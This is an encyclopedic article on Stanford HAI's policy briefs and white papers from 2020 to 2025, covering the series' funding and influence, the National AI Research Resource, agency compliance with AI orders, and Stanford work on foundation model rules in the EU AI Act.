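# Stanford HAI policy briefs and white papers, 2020 to 2025

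## The publication series: purpose, formats, funding and readers

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) opened in March 2019. It funds AI research across Stanford University's seven schools, runs courses, and advises governments. Since September 2020 it has published short policy briefs that summarize AI research for legislators, regulators and their staff. It has also published white papers, issue briefs, explainers of new laws, and formal replies to government consultations.

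Many of these texts deal with questions that governments were deciding at the time, including who should get the computing power needed for AI research, how the European Union should regulate large AI models, and whether developers should be free to release such models for anyone to download. They also cover whether US agencies carry out presidential orders on AI.

### Origins

HAI's co-directors in 2020, the philosopher and former Stanford provost John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, introduced the series in an open letter of 24 September, *Announcing the HAI Policy Brief Series* (2020). They wrote that government and civil society were "vital partners" in keeping human values central to the use of AI, and that the briefs would apply academic research to the problems these partners faced. They planned three lines of briefs. The main series would cover AI research in general,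 from the social sciences to international affairs. The second would draw on the Stanford School of Medicine and cover health care. The third would come from the Digital Economy Lab, a centre for studying work and technology that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson had started within HAI that February.

HAI published its first brief, *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), on 1 September. The brief analyzes how the federal government uses AI and summarizes research that HAI also funded.

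Two of its four authors appear often in HAI's policy work. Daniel Ho, a law professor, directs a Stanford lab that works with public agencies. He was still writing on the same subject in November 2026, when HAI published an issue brief he and two colleagues wrote on how agencies should evaluate AI tools. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar later became president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and helped lead a California state inquiry into advanced AI.

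### Formats

Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) defines a policy brief as a document that turns the main findings of already published academic articles into short recommendations. Journal reviewers may have checked the articles, but not the recommendations that the brief's authors draw from them.

White papers are longer and present original policy research. One from April 2022 set out a design for an AI research institute to be shared by like-minded countries. Issue briefs are short, like policy briefs, but their authors argue a position directly and don't need a prior study to summarise. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing power of companies at more than 1,000 times that of universities and calls on governments to keep investing in public sector AI. Its authors include Li and HAI's executive director, Russell Wald.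 The case may well be right, but readers should keep in mind that it comes from a university institute asking for public money for universities.

Explainers summarise a law or an executive order with little argument. A response to request is a submission to a public agency that has asked for comment, so the agency chooses the subject. HAI also lists its scholars' testimony to Congress.

| Format | Content | Listed for 2022 | September 2024 to August 2025 |
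|---|---|---|---|
| Policy brief | Short summary of existing research, with recommendations | 8 | 9 |
| Issue brief | Short direct analysis of a policy question | 0 | 2 |
| White paper | Long study with original policy research | 2 | 2 |
| Response to request | Submission to a public consultation | 4 | 4 |
| Explainer | Summary of a law, an order or key terms | 4 | not reported |

The 2022 column is a count of entries in *Policy Publications*, Stanford HAI's archived web listing, and in a later copy of it. The last column is the institute's own tally from its 2024–25 annual report. Neither count is exact. The 2022 listing omits at least one submission that HAI counted elsewhere, a comment on plans for a national research computing programme. The annual reports list five policy briefs for 2021–22, twelve for 2023–24 (about one a month) and nine for 2024–25.

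The labels are applied less consistently than the table suggests. HAI's 2021 text on the EU AI Act has "issue-brief" in its web address, but Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) and the archived listing both include it among the explainers, and the listing dates it March 2022. Three submissions to US agencies from early 2022 have "white-paper" in their addresses. Stanford HAI's *Issue Brief* page included a comment on a European Commission consultation paper, although such a comment is a response to request by the usual definition. Title and original date identify a text better than its label does, and any count by type could be off by a few.

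Authorship is also complicated because the same people work across HAI and two related groups, a research centre and Ho's lab. HAI founded the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) in August 2021 under the computer scientist Percy Liang. CRFM builds foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and studies how to govern them. HAI called Ho's lab, the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), a research partner in its 2024 report and a year later listed it among the labs that form part of the institute. Liang and Ho are both senior fellows of HAI.

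Much of the work on model regulation came out of this overlap. HAI, CRFM and RegLab wrote the 2023 issue brief on open models with a Princeton centre. But CRFM also publishes on its own website, and some of the texts that mattered most in the debate over regulating models, including the debate over the EU's rules, are CRFM posts rather than HAI briefs. In an early example from May 2022, CRFM scholars proposed a review board to help developers agree on norms for releasing models to researchers. The brief series contains only part of what Stanford scholars wrote on these questions.

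### Topics

Facial recognition was among the earliest subjects. In May 2020, HAI held a workshop on how to judge the technology's performance, with computer scientists, lawyers and people from government and industry. The workshop led to a white paper and a policy brief, which are both in the online library Digital Government Hub.

Health care has been the most durable of the three lines that Etchemendy and Li announced. The earliest entries in *Policy Publications* include an October 2020 brief on fairness in the data used to train medical AI. Four of the eight policy briefs listed for 2022 concern medicine or health insurance, including one on how the Food and Drug Administration approves AI devices and another on the risks of medical AI that can detect a patient's race. The digital economy line is much harder to find. Judging by their titles, none of the 2022 briefs is about work or growth.

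After that the subject matter shifted towards generative AI. The listings for the second half of 2023 and early 2024 include ten policy briefs dated between September 2023 and June 2024. Six of them have titles about models that produce text or images, compared with none of the eight from 2022. One of the six, from May 2024, covers the risk that language models would escalate conflicts if armed forces or diplomats relied on them. Others deal with copyright, stereotypes in generated pictures, and the use of chatbots in psychotherapy.

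HAI used other formats for longer or more technical subjects. A February 2023 issue brief on testing language models drew on HELM, CRFM's set of common benchmarks. A February 2024 white paper covered privacy law and the data that AI developers collect. In 2024–25 HAI published *Mind the (Language) Gap*, a white paper on why language models work badly in languages with little digital text. It proposes investment, community-led development and fair ownership of data.

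### Funding

HAI depends mainly on gifts. For 2019–20, Stanford HAI (2021) reported income of $17.8 million, 84 per cent of it from gifts, and listed $2 million in Amazon cloud computing credits among its research support. Policy programmes and the dissemination of research cost $153,212 that year, about 2 per cent of spending. Income reached $39.1 million in the 2024 financial year and $36.2 million in 2025, when "gifts and other income" made up 83.5 per cent. That category is too broad to show how much comes from companies. The newer accounts don't list policy work separately, so they don't show what the publications cost.

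Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee pay for HAI's largest research grants. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also chairs HAI's advisory council. Steve and Roberta Denning supported HAI's smaller seed grants in the early years, and Steve Denning is a vice chair of the council. HAI thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Bob and Dottie King for supporting its policy programme.

Companies contribute through an affiliate programme, which HAI described in its 2024 report as the largest at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists McKinsey, PepsiCo and LVMH among the new members for 2022–23, and American Express, PwC and SAP joined the year after. These are mostly firms that use AI, but AI developers also contribute. Microsoft and Google supplied the $1.8 million in cloud credits that HAI gave to researchers in 2023–24. People also move between HAI and the AI industry. Michael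 Sellitto, HAI's deputy director, left in June 2022 to run geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer, was a visiting fellow at HAI while also a managing director at Scale AI.

HAI's rule bars donors from dictating topics or blocking publication. Some evidence suggests this works for individual papers. In October 2023, while HAI was taking credits from Google and Microsoft, CRFM scholars published an index that graded ten leading model developers on openness about their products, and HAI later described the result as an "alarming lack of transparency". But a rule about publication doesn't determine which projects get funded. Companies in the affiliate programme fund particular lines of research, including an extension of HELM to financial tasks, and readers can't tell from a list of published papers which questions went unstudied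 because nobody funded them.

### Readers and evidence of influence

HAI actively brings its work to officials' attention. In 2023–24 its staff and scholars dealt with 42 congressional offices and committees, 18 federal agencies, 15 foreign government offices and 13 California agencies and legislative offices. Every August it brings congressional staff to Stanford for a three-day course, which more than 75 had attended by 2024. It sometimes times publications to coincide with events. A February 2024 brief on liability for harm caused by medical AI appeared as one of its authors, Michelle Mello, testified on health care AI before the Senate Finance Committee.

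All this makes the effect of any single text hard to isolate, because a senator's aide may have read the brief, heard the testimony, or met the author socially.

Figures for the whole series are little help in judging its influence. In its annual reports for 2021–22, 2023–24 and 2024–25, HAI counts publications, meetings and people trained. It also counts downloads of the AI Index, its yearly collection of statistics on the field, whose 2025 edition had 114,497 by that September. None of the three reports gives the number of times official documents cite the policy publications. HAI wrote only that the twelve briefs from 2023–24 were "widely received". Influence therefore has to be judged case by case, using four kinds of evidence.

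A named citation in an official document is the most solid evidence that a government used a publication. The AI Index, which is separate from the brief series, provides a comparable example. Members of the Canadian parliament consulted its team about facial recognition, and their committee then used data from the index in its report on how to regulate the technology. A citation shows that somebody in government found the text useful, but not that it changed a decision, since officials also cite work that supports what they already meant to do.

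Governments sometimes adopt what HAI scholars recommended without naming them. The more unusual the recommendation, the stronger the evidence that HAI influenced the decision. HAI first proposed a national AI research resource in March 2019 and lobbied for it for years, but many universities had reason to call for more public computing power. A match in an unusual detail, such as a threshold or a definition, would be much stronger evidence, provided the HAI text came first.

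Appointments are a different kind of evidence. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked Li, Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, to advise the state on advanced AI, according to the *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). Rob Reich, a political theorist and senior fellow at HAI, had joined the US AI Safety Institute as a senior adviser that April. Such posts give an author a direct way to shape policy, but the publications may not have led to the appointments. Li was one of the world's best-known AI researchers before HAI existed, and a governor may appoint someone without having read their papers.

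HAI's own claims of influence need the most checking. The institute has written that US officials "widely adopted" its framework for judging the risks of open models, and that the California group's report was a reference point in the debates that led to SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. HAI has an obvious interest in making such claims, and its 2024 report closes with an appeal for donations. The claims may still be true, and some are easy to test. HAI reports that Ho worked with San Francisco to deploy a system for searching legal codes that an HAI brief had described. Politico covered the project in June 2025, and it is possible to check whether the city uses the software. A claim to have shaped a debate can't be checked so directly, and it is weak evidence until a citation or closely matching wording in the law supports it.

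## US federal policy: the National AI Research Resource and checks on AI orders

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers and students computing power, data and training for work on AI. Four Stanford authors published a detailed design for it in 2021, after HAI had campaigned for its creation. Separately, HAI scholars have checked whether federal agencies do what laws and presidential orders on AI require.

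### From a university campaign to an act of Congress

On 28 March 2020 Etchemendy and Li asked Congress and the president to set up a task force to plan a "National Research Cloud". They argued in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020) that universities were short of computing power and large datasets. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train its chatbot Meena, more than academic labs could afford. The government held health and weather records that researchers struggled to get. A national cloud would offer both computing power and data in one secure place. Etchemendy said in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* that somebody at a college in a state like Kansas had no way to do such research.

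HAI had also recruited the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter, but its accounts conflict on whether it published the letter in March 2020. Etchemendy and Li wrote that month that they were holding it back because university leaders were busy with the pandemic. According to the 2021 white paper, HAI published it that same month. The earlier account is probably more reliable because it was written at the time. If so, the public document was the co-directors' own appeal, which mentioned the 22 universities' support.

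Congress enacted the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act set up the kind of body HAI had asked for, to plan a system combining computing with government data. Li became one of the task force's twelve members that June. Others included a vice president of Google Cloud and the head of a university supercomputing centre in Texas.

Stanford had lobbied for the Act. Russell Wald, then HAI's director of policy, had built a coalition of universities, civil society groups and companies and lobbied Congress himself. The white paper, which Wald co-wrote, discloses this in its opening pages. The disclosure is a reason to be careful with HAI's later judgements of its own success, but it is also good evidence that HAI helped bring the Act about, since the request came first and Congress adopted its specific form. It is harder to say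 how much HAI's work mattered, because the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, also strongly endorsed the idea.

The Act came nine months before the white paper, so the paper could have influenced only the design of the programme.

### The 2021 design

*Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) sets out that design. Ho, King, Wald and Christopher Wan, a law and business student, developed it with students on a Stanford Law School course. In August 2021 they held a feedback session whose participants included staff from both houses of Congress.

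The main choice was whether the government should rent computers or own them. Renting from companies such as Amazon would get the programme started quickly, with software that many researchers already knew. A new public supercomputer would take about two years to build once a contractor was chosen, but renting would cost more in the long run. "Building a National AI Research Resource" compared five years of Amazon's cloud service with Summit, a $200 million supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Under constant use, and with a 10 per cent discount, the cloud cost 7.5 times as much as Summit, and the government would have needed an 88 per cent discount to break even. If use rose and fell sharply, the ratio dropped to 2.8, because cloud customers pay only for what they use.

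They recommended that the government subsidise commercial cloud services at once, building on the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s existing CloudBank programme. Meanwhile, it would run a pilot of public infrastructure to find out whether a government centre could be as easy to use. The cost figures are rough because they hold prices fixed for five years in a market that changes quickly, but other comparisons also found that commercial clouds cost more. A study of Purdue University's own cluster put three commercial clouds at 2.7 to 5.5 times its cost, and Compute Canada, which served Canadian universities, estimated 4 to 10 times.

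Access would start with principal investigators, the researchers (mostly faculty) whom a university certifies to lead research projects. Federal grant programmes already use this test, so the new programme would not need a new one. Limiting access to AI specialists would have favoured the few universities that employ most of them and shut out biologists or historians who wanted to apply AI. Opening it to everyone was impractical, with nearly 20 million college students and more than 31 million small businesses in the country. Students would get access by working with faculty. The proposal excluded companies on the grounds that the shortage was in long-term, non-commercial research and that firms could set up subsidiaries to get around eligibility rules.

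Every eligible researcher would receive a base level of computing without competing for it, to limit administrative work. NSF needs nearly 240,000 reviews a year to judge its grant proposals, and reviewing every small computing request the same way would slow research and burden reviewers. Compute Canada already gave all faculty a default share, and most research groups found it met their needs. Researchers who needed more would apply through a streamlined, merit-based process.

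Government data was the harder part of the plan because agencies negotiate access separately, with different forms and legal teams, and researchers often succeed only if they know somebody inside. Ho and colleagues proposed tiers based on sensitivity. Any registered faculty member could use low-risk data, while riskier data would require approval for a particular project and, in some cases, a security clearance. They wanted to begin with data such as satellite images, which raise few privacy problems, and leave tax and veterans' records for later. They also warned that combining two harmless datasets can identify the people in them. To persuade agencies to contribute data, the programme would let them use its computers.

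Privacy law also influenced the choice of organisation. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the sharing of personal data between agencies, so the paper advised against creating a new federal agency. It instead recommended a federally funded research and development centre, which an agency sponsors but a university, non-profit or company runs. Such centres get unusually close access to their sponsor's data, but they have a record of cost overruns and ageing equipment, and a centre tied to one agency may struggle to get data from others. The paper therefore proposed that a public-private partnership take over in the long run, with agencies, academics and technology companies sharing its governance.

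The paper itself raised the objection that a programme meant to reduce universities' dependence on large technology companies would strengthen those companies by paying them for cloud services. It answered that some private involvement was unavoidable, since a public supercomputer would also need chips from a concentrated industry and probably a large contractor to build it, and that public infrastructure would take time to build. It also conceded that the programme would not stop power from concentrating in the technology industry and was no substitute for antitrust policy.

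This answers only part of the objection. The government would own a machine after buying it once, but renting leaves it with a bill and researchers who are used to one company's software. The answer also depends on the move to public infrastructure happening, and the paper recommended only a pilot. HAI was receiving money and cloud credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft at the time. The short-term plan would have suited those companies but the cost comparison would not, which counts in favour of the authors' independence.

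### What the task force took up

The NAIRR Task Force (2022) published its preliminary recommendations in May 2022. Ho, King and colleagues (2022) replied in July with *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations*, which said that a large majority of the task force's recommendations "aligned very closely" with the white paper. They named six that they agreed with, mostly on data access and management. They asked for changes or gave further advice on four others, which concerned who could use the resource, who should own the computers, and how requests and research ethics should be reviewed.

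The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources. It would be spent in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart, to keep the resources up to date.

| Question | White paper, 2021 | Task force's final report, 2023 |
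|---|---|---|
| Computing | Commercial cloud first, with a pilot of public machines | A mix of public and commercial providers |
| Main users | Faculty who lead projects, and their students | Researchers, teachers and students, including those at non-profits, agencies and small firms with federal research grants |
| Small requests | A base allowance for every eligible researcher | A simple form for about $1,000 of computing, with an answer in under two weeks |
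| Large requests | A streamlined, merit-based process | Quarterly peer review, or an award from a funding agency |
| Government data | Tiers based on sensitivity | An open zone and a secure zone to start with |
| Organisation | A federally funded research centre, later a public-private partnership | An outside operator, with NSF in charge of funding and oversight |
| Ethics | Impact statements for large requests, and a review of complaints afterwards | An ethics advisory board, with criteria for judging proposals |

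The plans are similar overall, but most of the shared features had earlier sources. The short form for small requests closely resembles the "startup allocations" of XSEDE, an NSF-funded network of supercomputers that the white paper cited as a model. Both documents drew on the Five Safes, a set of rules for handling sensitive data that the UK Data Service already used. Two groups of experts studying the same programmes could well have arrived at similar plans independently.

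The points on which HAI asked for something different are better evidence of its influence. In 2022 Ho and colleagues wanted only universities to have access for the first three years, but the task force kept small firms with federal grants among the main users. Wald played this down in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), saying that such firms would have access only "at limited levels", but the final report applies that limit to other private-sector researchers. Wald also regretted that the task force had not said more about computing, because HAI's figures supported a gradual shift to public machines. HAI partly got its way on small requests, which would receive a light review rather than the automatic access it wanted.

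Li's seat on the task force makes the paper's effect even harder to isolate, because she could argue HAI's case in person. HAI clearly helped get the task force created, but there is much weaker evidence that its white paper changed the task force's recommendations.

### The pilot and its successor

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required NSF to launch a NAIRR pilot within 90 days, and NSF did so in January 2024. The pilot relied on computing and other resources from federal agencies and companies because Congress had not approved the $2.6 billion.

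The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in July 2023, would have given the resource a permanent basis in law. HAI's web page for its white paper *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) describes the bill as "born from" HAI's proposal. That fairly describes where the idea came from, though the task force had also supplied draft legislation. Committees in both chambers approved versions of the bill in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. House members reintroduced it in March 2025.

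Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the NAIRR programme continued. Trump's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, supported the pilot and called for a "lean and sustainable" capability to operate NAIRR. That September, NSF invited bids to run an operations centre in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). According to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent.

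NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the award is $35 million over five years. The new centre will build a national portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data. This follows the task force's plan for an outside operator under NSF. The task force had ties to both sites, as its members included the Texas centre's director and a professor from the University of California, San Diego.

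The money is far below the plan. The task force budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for the operator alone, and the award works out at $7 million a year. NSF is also spending $100 million on regional computing hubs, initially ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). Together, the award and the hubs come to about 5 per cent of the $2.6 billion. Total support is larger, because NSF funds supercomputers and data projects through other programmes and companies contribute their own resources. In July 2026 the government also pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly funded science, but the White House's senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

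By September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 research projects that the pilot had supported. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. Canada has far fewer people, but about 16,000 researchers used Compute Canada's machines when Ho and colleagues studied it. The gap is smaller than it looks because a project can have many members, but the pilot still falls far short of the default access for faculty that the white paper proposed.

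More than 25 private partners, including large technology companies, take part, so the earlier objection about dependence on them still applies. A large public computing facility that NSF is funding in Texas should reduce that dependence.

### Did agencies carry out their orders?

In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a white paper from HAI and RegLab. They checked whether federal agencies had completed specific AI tasks assigned under three measures. A February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI led to a requirement that agencies publish plans for regulating the technology. A December 2020 order on trustworthy AI required agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the White House budget office to issue guidance on those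 uses and the federal personnel office to identify the skills needed for AI work.

The paper lists 45 requirements drawn from a line-by-line reading of the texts and reports a search of public records for evidence that each had been met. The search confirmed fewer than 40 per cent. Of the agencies examined, 88 per cent had not published the required regulatory plan. About half had published no inventory, including some that were known to use machine learning.

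Public records don't show whether an agency ignored a task or completed it without announcing it, so the true rate of compliance was probably higher than the paper's figure, by an unknown amount. A simple percentage also gives a missed deadline for a minor report the same weight as missing government-wide guidance. These problems matter less for the inventories, because the order required agencies to publish them, with some exceptions, so an unexplained absence was itself a failure to comply.

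The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and had better access to them, later found similar problems. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it had reviewed listed a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 gave complete information about each use. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The audit's findings support Stanford's, but they don't show that the white paper prompted the audit or changed its conclusions.

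Ho raised the problem with the Senate's homeland security committee in May 2023, when he testified on AI in government. His testimony shows little more than that Congress heard the argument. The budget office issued the guidance in March 2024, about two and a half years late. By then Biden's order had set it a new deadline, which explains the release more directly than Ho's argument does.

That order contained many more requirements for HAI scholars to track. They counted 150, including a report on AI models with openly available weights, and published a tracker within weeks. In early 2024 they assessed what agencies had done in the first 90 days, after the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then. The scholars found substantial progress but could not confirm all of it from public records. NSF had publicly launched the NAIRR pilot, but agencies' assessments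 of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, were not public, so outsiders could not check that they had been completed. There are good reasons to keep some of that material secret, and the scholars' case for transparency is strongest where agencies could have published at least a summary. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended most of these duties before anyone could judge their longer-term results.

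### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered his advisers to write an action plan for AI, and the administration then asked the public for suggestions. Scholars from HAI, CRFM and RegLab replied in March 2025, asking the government to promote open innovation, invest in scientific research, base AI rules on evidence, and give agencies the money and expertise to govern the technology.

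The Plan includes measures related to all four requests. It encourages open models, backs NAIRR, calls for better ways to evaluate AI systems, and proposes a programme to move AI specialists between agencies. But the administration had received more than 10,000 comments, and many companies and universities wanted the same things. The Plan also contains measures outside those requests, such as steering federal AI funding away from states whose AI laws the administration considers burdensome.

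HAI did have a personal connection to the Plan through Michael Kratsios, the former HAI visiting fellow. He was one of the officials responsible for it as head of the White House science office. He had also attended the 2021 feedback session on the NAIRR white paper, so he knew about the proposal long before he was in a position to support it. But by 2025 NAIRR was a running programme with users and company partners across the country, and he had plenty of reasons to keep it that didn't depend on anything HAI had written.

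## Foundation model regulation and the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. Stanford scholars wrote about it throughout, though HAI published only some of their work. Three people with Stanford ties later helped draft guidance for the Act as appointees of the EU's AI Office.

### The Commission's 2021 proposal

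The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, presented its plan for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. That June, HAI published a summary, *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Marietje Schaake, a policy fellow at the institute and former member of the European Parliament. The plan would regulate AI mainly according to how it is used (Schaake, 2021).

The proposed EU AI Act would ban four uses of AI: subliminal manipulation that can cause harm, exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Police could still use biometric identification to find missing children, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in serious crimes.

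Most of the rules concerned "high-risk" systems. These were safety components in products that EU law already regulated, and AI used in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. Before selling such a system, a developer would have to carry out a "conformity assessment", a check on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and security. Most developers would do this themselves and report the results, but an independent body would assess facial recognition and similar systems. Developers would also have to monitor their systems after sale, because a system that keeps learning can change.

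Schaake mostly described the plan, but she also pointed out that it would give more power to the organisations that write technical standards. Regulators would presume that a high-risk system complied with the law if it met the official European standards.

The European Commission had not anticipated ChatGPT, and its proposed AI Act had no separate rules for foundation models. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that rules based on intended use were a poor fit for models that customers can adapt to many uses, each with its own risks. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the Act, which placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models.

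### Grading developers against a draft

The next day, CRFM published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, in which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) concluded that the big developers largely did not comply with those duties. Daniel Zhang, one of the four authors, managed policy initiatives at HAI, but the study was a CRFM post and not part of HAI's brief series.

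The paper identified 22 requirements for foundation model developers in the Parliament's text and assessed the 12 that could be judged from public information. Of those 12, three concerned training data, two computing, four the model itself and three its deployment. Each requirement had its own scale from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 48. The paper graded ten developers on their flagship models.

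The two lead authors scored every developer separately before the whole team settled the final marks. Their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two scorers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If they would have given the same mark 30 per cent of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.74 would mean that they actually agreed on about 82 per cent of marks. This agreement is substantial, but it shows only that both people applied the scales in much the same way, and a court might have read the requirements quite differently.

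BLOOM, an open model from a project led by the company Hugging Face, scored highest, with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 got 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, according to Tech Brew's *Stanford: Most large AI systems don't meet proposed EU requirements*. Anthropic got 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha 5, as Axios reported in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). Most developers scored poorly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing.

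Developers that released their models openly tended to disclose more about how they built them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing. Companies that kept control of their models did better on deployment, partly because a developer can't easily monitor a model that anyone can download. PaLM 2, for example, earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment.

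To show that the duties were feasible, the authors took the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's marks on each requirement. The total was 42 points, almost 90 per cent of the maximum. At least one of the two could therefore meet most of the requirements well, but this does not show that a single developer could. OpenAI's release was closed and Hugging Face's was open, and the study's results suggest that each approach makes some duties harder. The authors' estimate that many developers could reach the high 30s or 40s is plausible, but it remains a judgement.

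The scores measured what developers had made public, under one institution's draft of the Act. Anthropic scored 7 points because it had published little of what the scales rewarded, though it may still have kept records and run tests. Bommasani and colleagues said their reading was "not genuine statutory interpretation", and Zhang gave Tech Brew a similar warning. The researchers had also left out some of the most demanding duties because outsiders couldn't judge them, so full compliance would have been harder than the scores implied.

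The study got attention quickly. Axios reported that it would feature in a hearing of the US House Science Committee, and its lead authors discussed it on *The Tech Brief*, a podcast from the EU politics news outlet Euractiv. Bruegel cited it when suggesting how regulators might identify the most important models. But the Parliament had already adopted the duties, so the study can't have prompted them.

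### The two-tier proposal and the final Act

By late November 2023, the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, could not agree on how to regulate foundation models. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves with minimal requirements. On 1 December, five Stanford scholars, including Bommasani, Ho, Schaake and Liang, published a proposal in Stanford CRFM's *Towards Compromise* (2023). They presented it as common ground between the negotiators, not as the law they thought best.

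Their lower tier would apply to all foundation models from commercial or well-funded developers. These developers would register each model in a public EU database and publish a report on its training data, computing, energy use, abilities, risks and test results. The authors rated the technical cost of each item as "minimal" or "some", since developers should already have most of the information. The ratings left out legal fees, which could be considerable for a company disclosing data that others own.

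An upper tier would cover "high-impact" models. Their developers would also have to secure them against theft, try to make them misbehave in adversarial tests, give approved outside auditors access to them, and report harmful incidents to a government platform. Users and other outsiders could submit reports too.

A model would enter the upper tier because of its demonstrated effect on society, measured by figures such as its number of users, paying customers or applications built on it. The EU's new AI Office would set the threshold. The reasoning was that governments should scrutinize most closely the models that affect the most people, however much computing went into them. The drawback is that nobody can count a model's users before its release, while a developer knows its computing use in advance. The authors also admitted that developers disclosed too little for them to say where the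 threshold should be.

Negotiators reached a political agreement later that month, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. That day CRFM published a comparison, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024). They counted 25 requirements for "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for something very close to foundation models, and sorted them by who had to meet each one and who would receive any information.

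| Question | Stanford proposal, December 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Default test for the upper tier | Demonstrated impact, such as number of users | At least 10²⁵ computing operations in training |
| Main recipients of information | The public | Regulators and firms building on the model |
| Summary of training data | Public | Public |
| Access for outside auditors | Required in the upper tier | Not required |
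| Reports of harm | From developers, users and others | From developers in the upper tier |

The training data summary is the only public disclosure the Act specifically requires for these models. A developer can therefore comply with most of the Act's disclosure rules while telling the public very little, which would have scored poorly in the 2023 study. Estimates in August 2024 put eight models from seven developers above the computing threshold. The AI Office can also consider how many business customers or registered users a model has, so demonstrated impact remains a secondary test.

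The two-tier structure is poor evidence that the Stanford proposal influenced the Act. The Commission had suggested a "two-tier compromise solution" at talks on 2 and 3 October, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023). Open Future, a European advocacy group, thought the idea resembled its own July paper. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, proposed extra checks for "high-impact" models on 7 November, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Stanford authors credited Spain with the two tiers.

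Bommasani and colleagues found that their proposal and the Act had simplified the Parliament's training data summary in exactly the same way, by dropping its specific focus on copyright. This detail fits a claim of influence better, but negotiators looking for a compromise could easily have made the change on their own.

The more distinctive proposals fared worse. The Act made impact a secondary test and left out access for outside auditors and incident reports from third parties. According to Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023), Bommasani raised researchers' access to models at an HAI panel in July 2023, and Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, promised to take it up immediately. The final Act still did not include researcher access. CRFM says that it also engaged extensively with EU legislators in these months. Those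 conversations may have changed smaller things, but the public texts don't show it.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act describes its duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms, so the AI Office appointed independent experts to write a code explaining how to meet them. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the experts' names. Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. Schaake chaired the group on how companies should govern the risks of the most advanced models, and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student at Stanford, was one of its vice-chairs.

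These posts are the strongest link between Stanford and the EU's rules, because the three could propose and revise official wording. However, the link is the people themselves, not HAI's publications. The AI Office said it chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, with attention to gender and geography. They worked with hundreds of participants and received more than 300 submissions on each of the first two drafts, so it would be hard to attribute any clause to one of them.

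The chairs also had to work within the Act. Bommasani had long argued for public disclosure, but the third draft committed developers to give their documentation to firms building on their models and, on request, to the AI Office. It contained two commitments for developers in general and 16 more for those whose models posed "systemic risk", the Act's upper tier.

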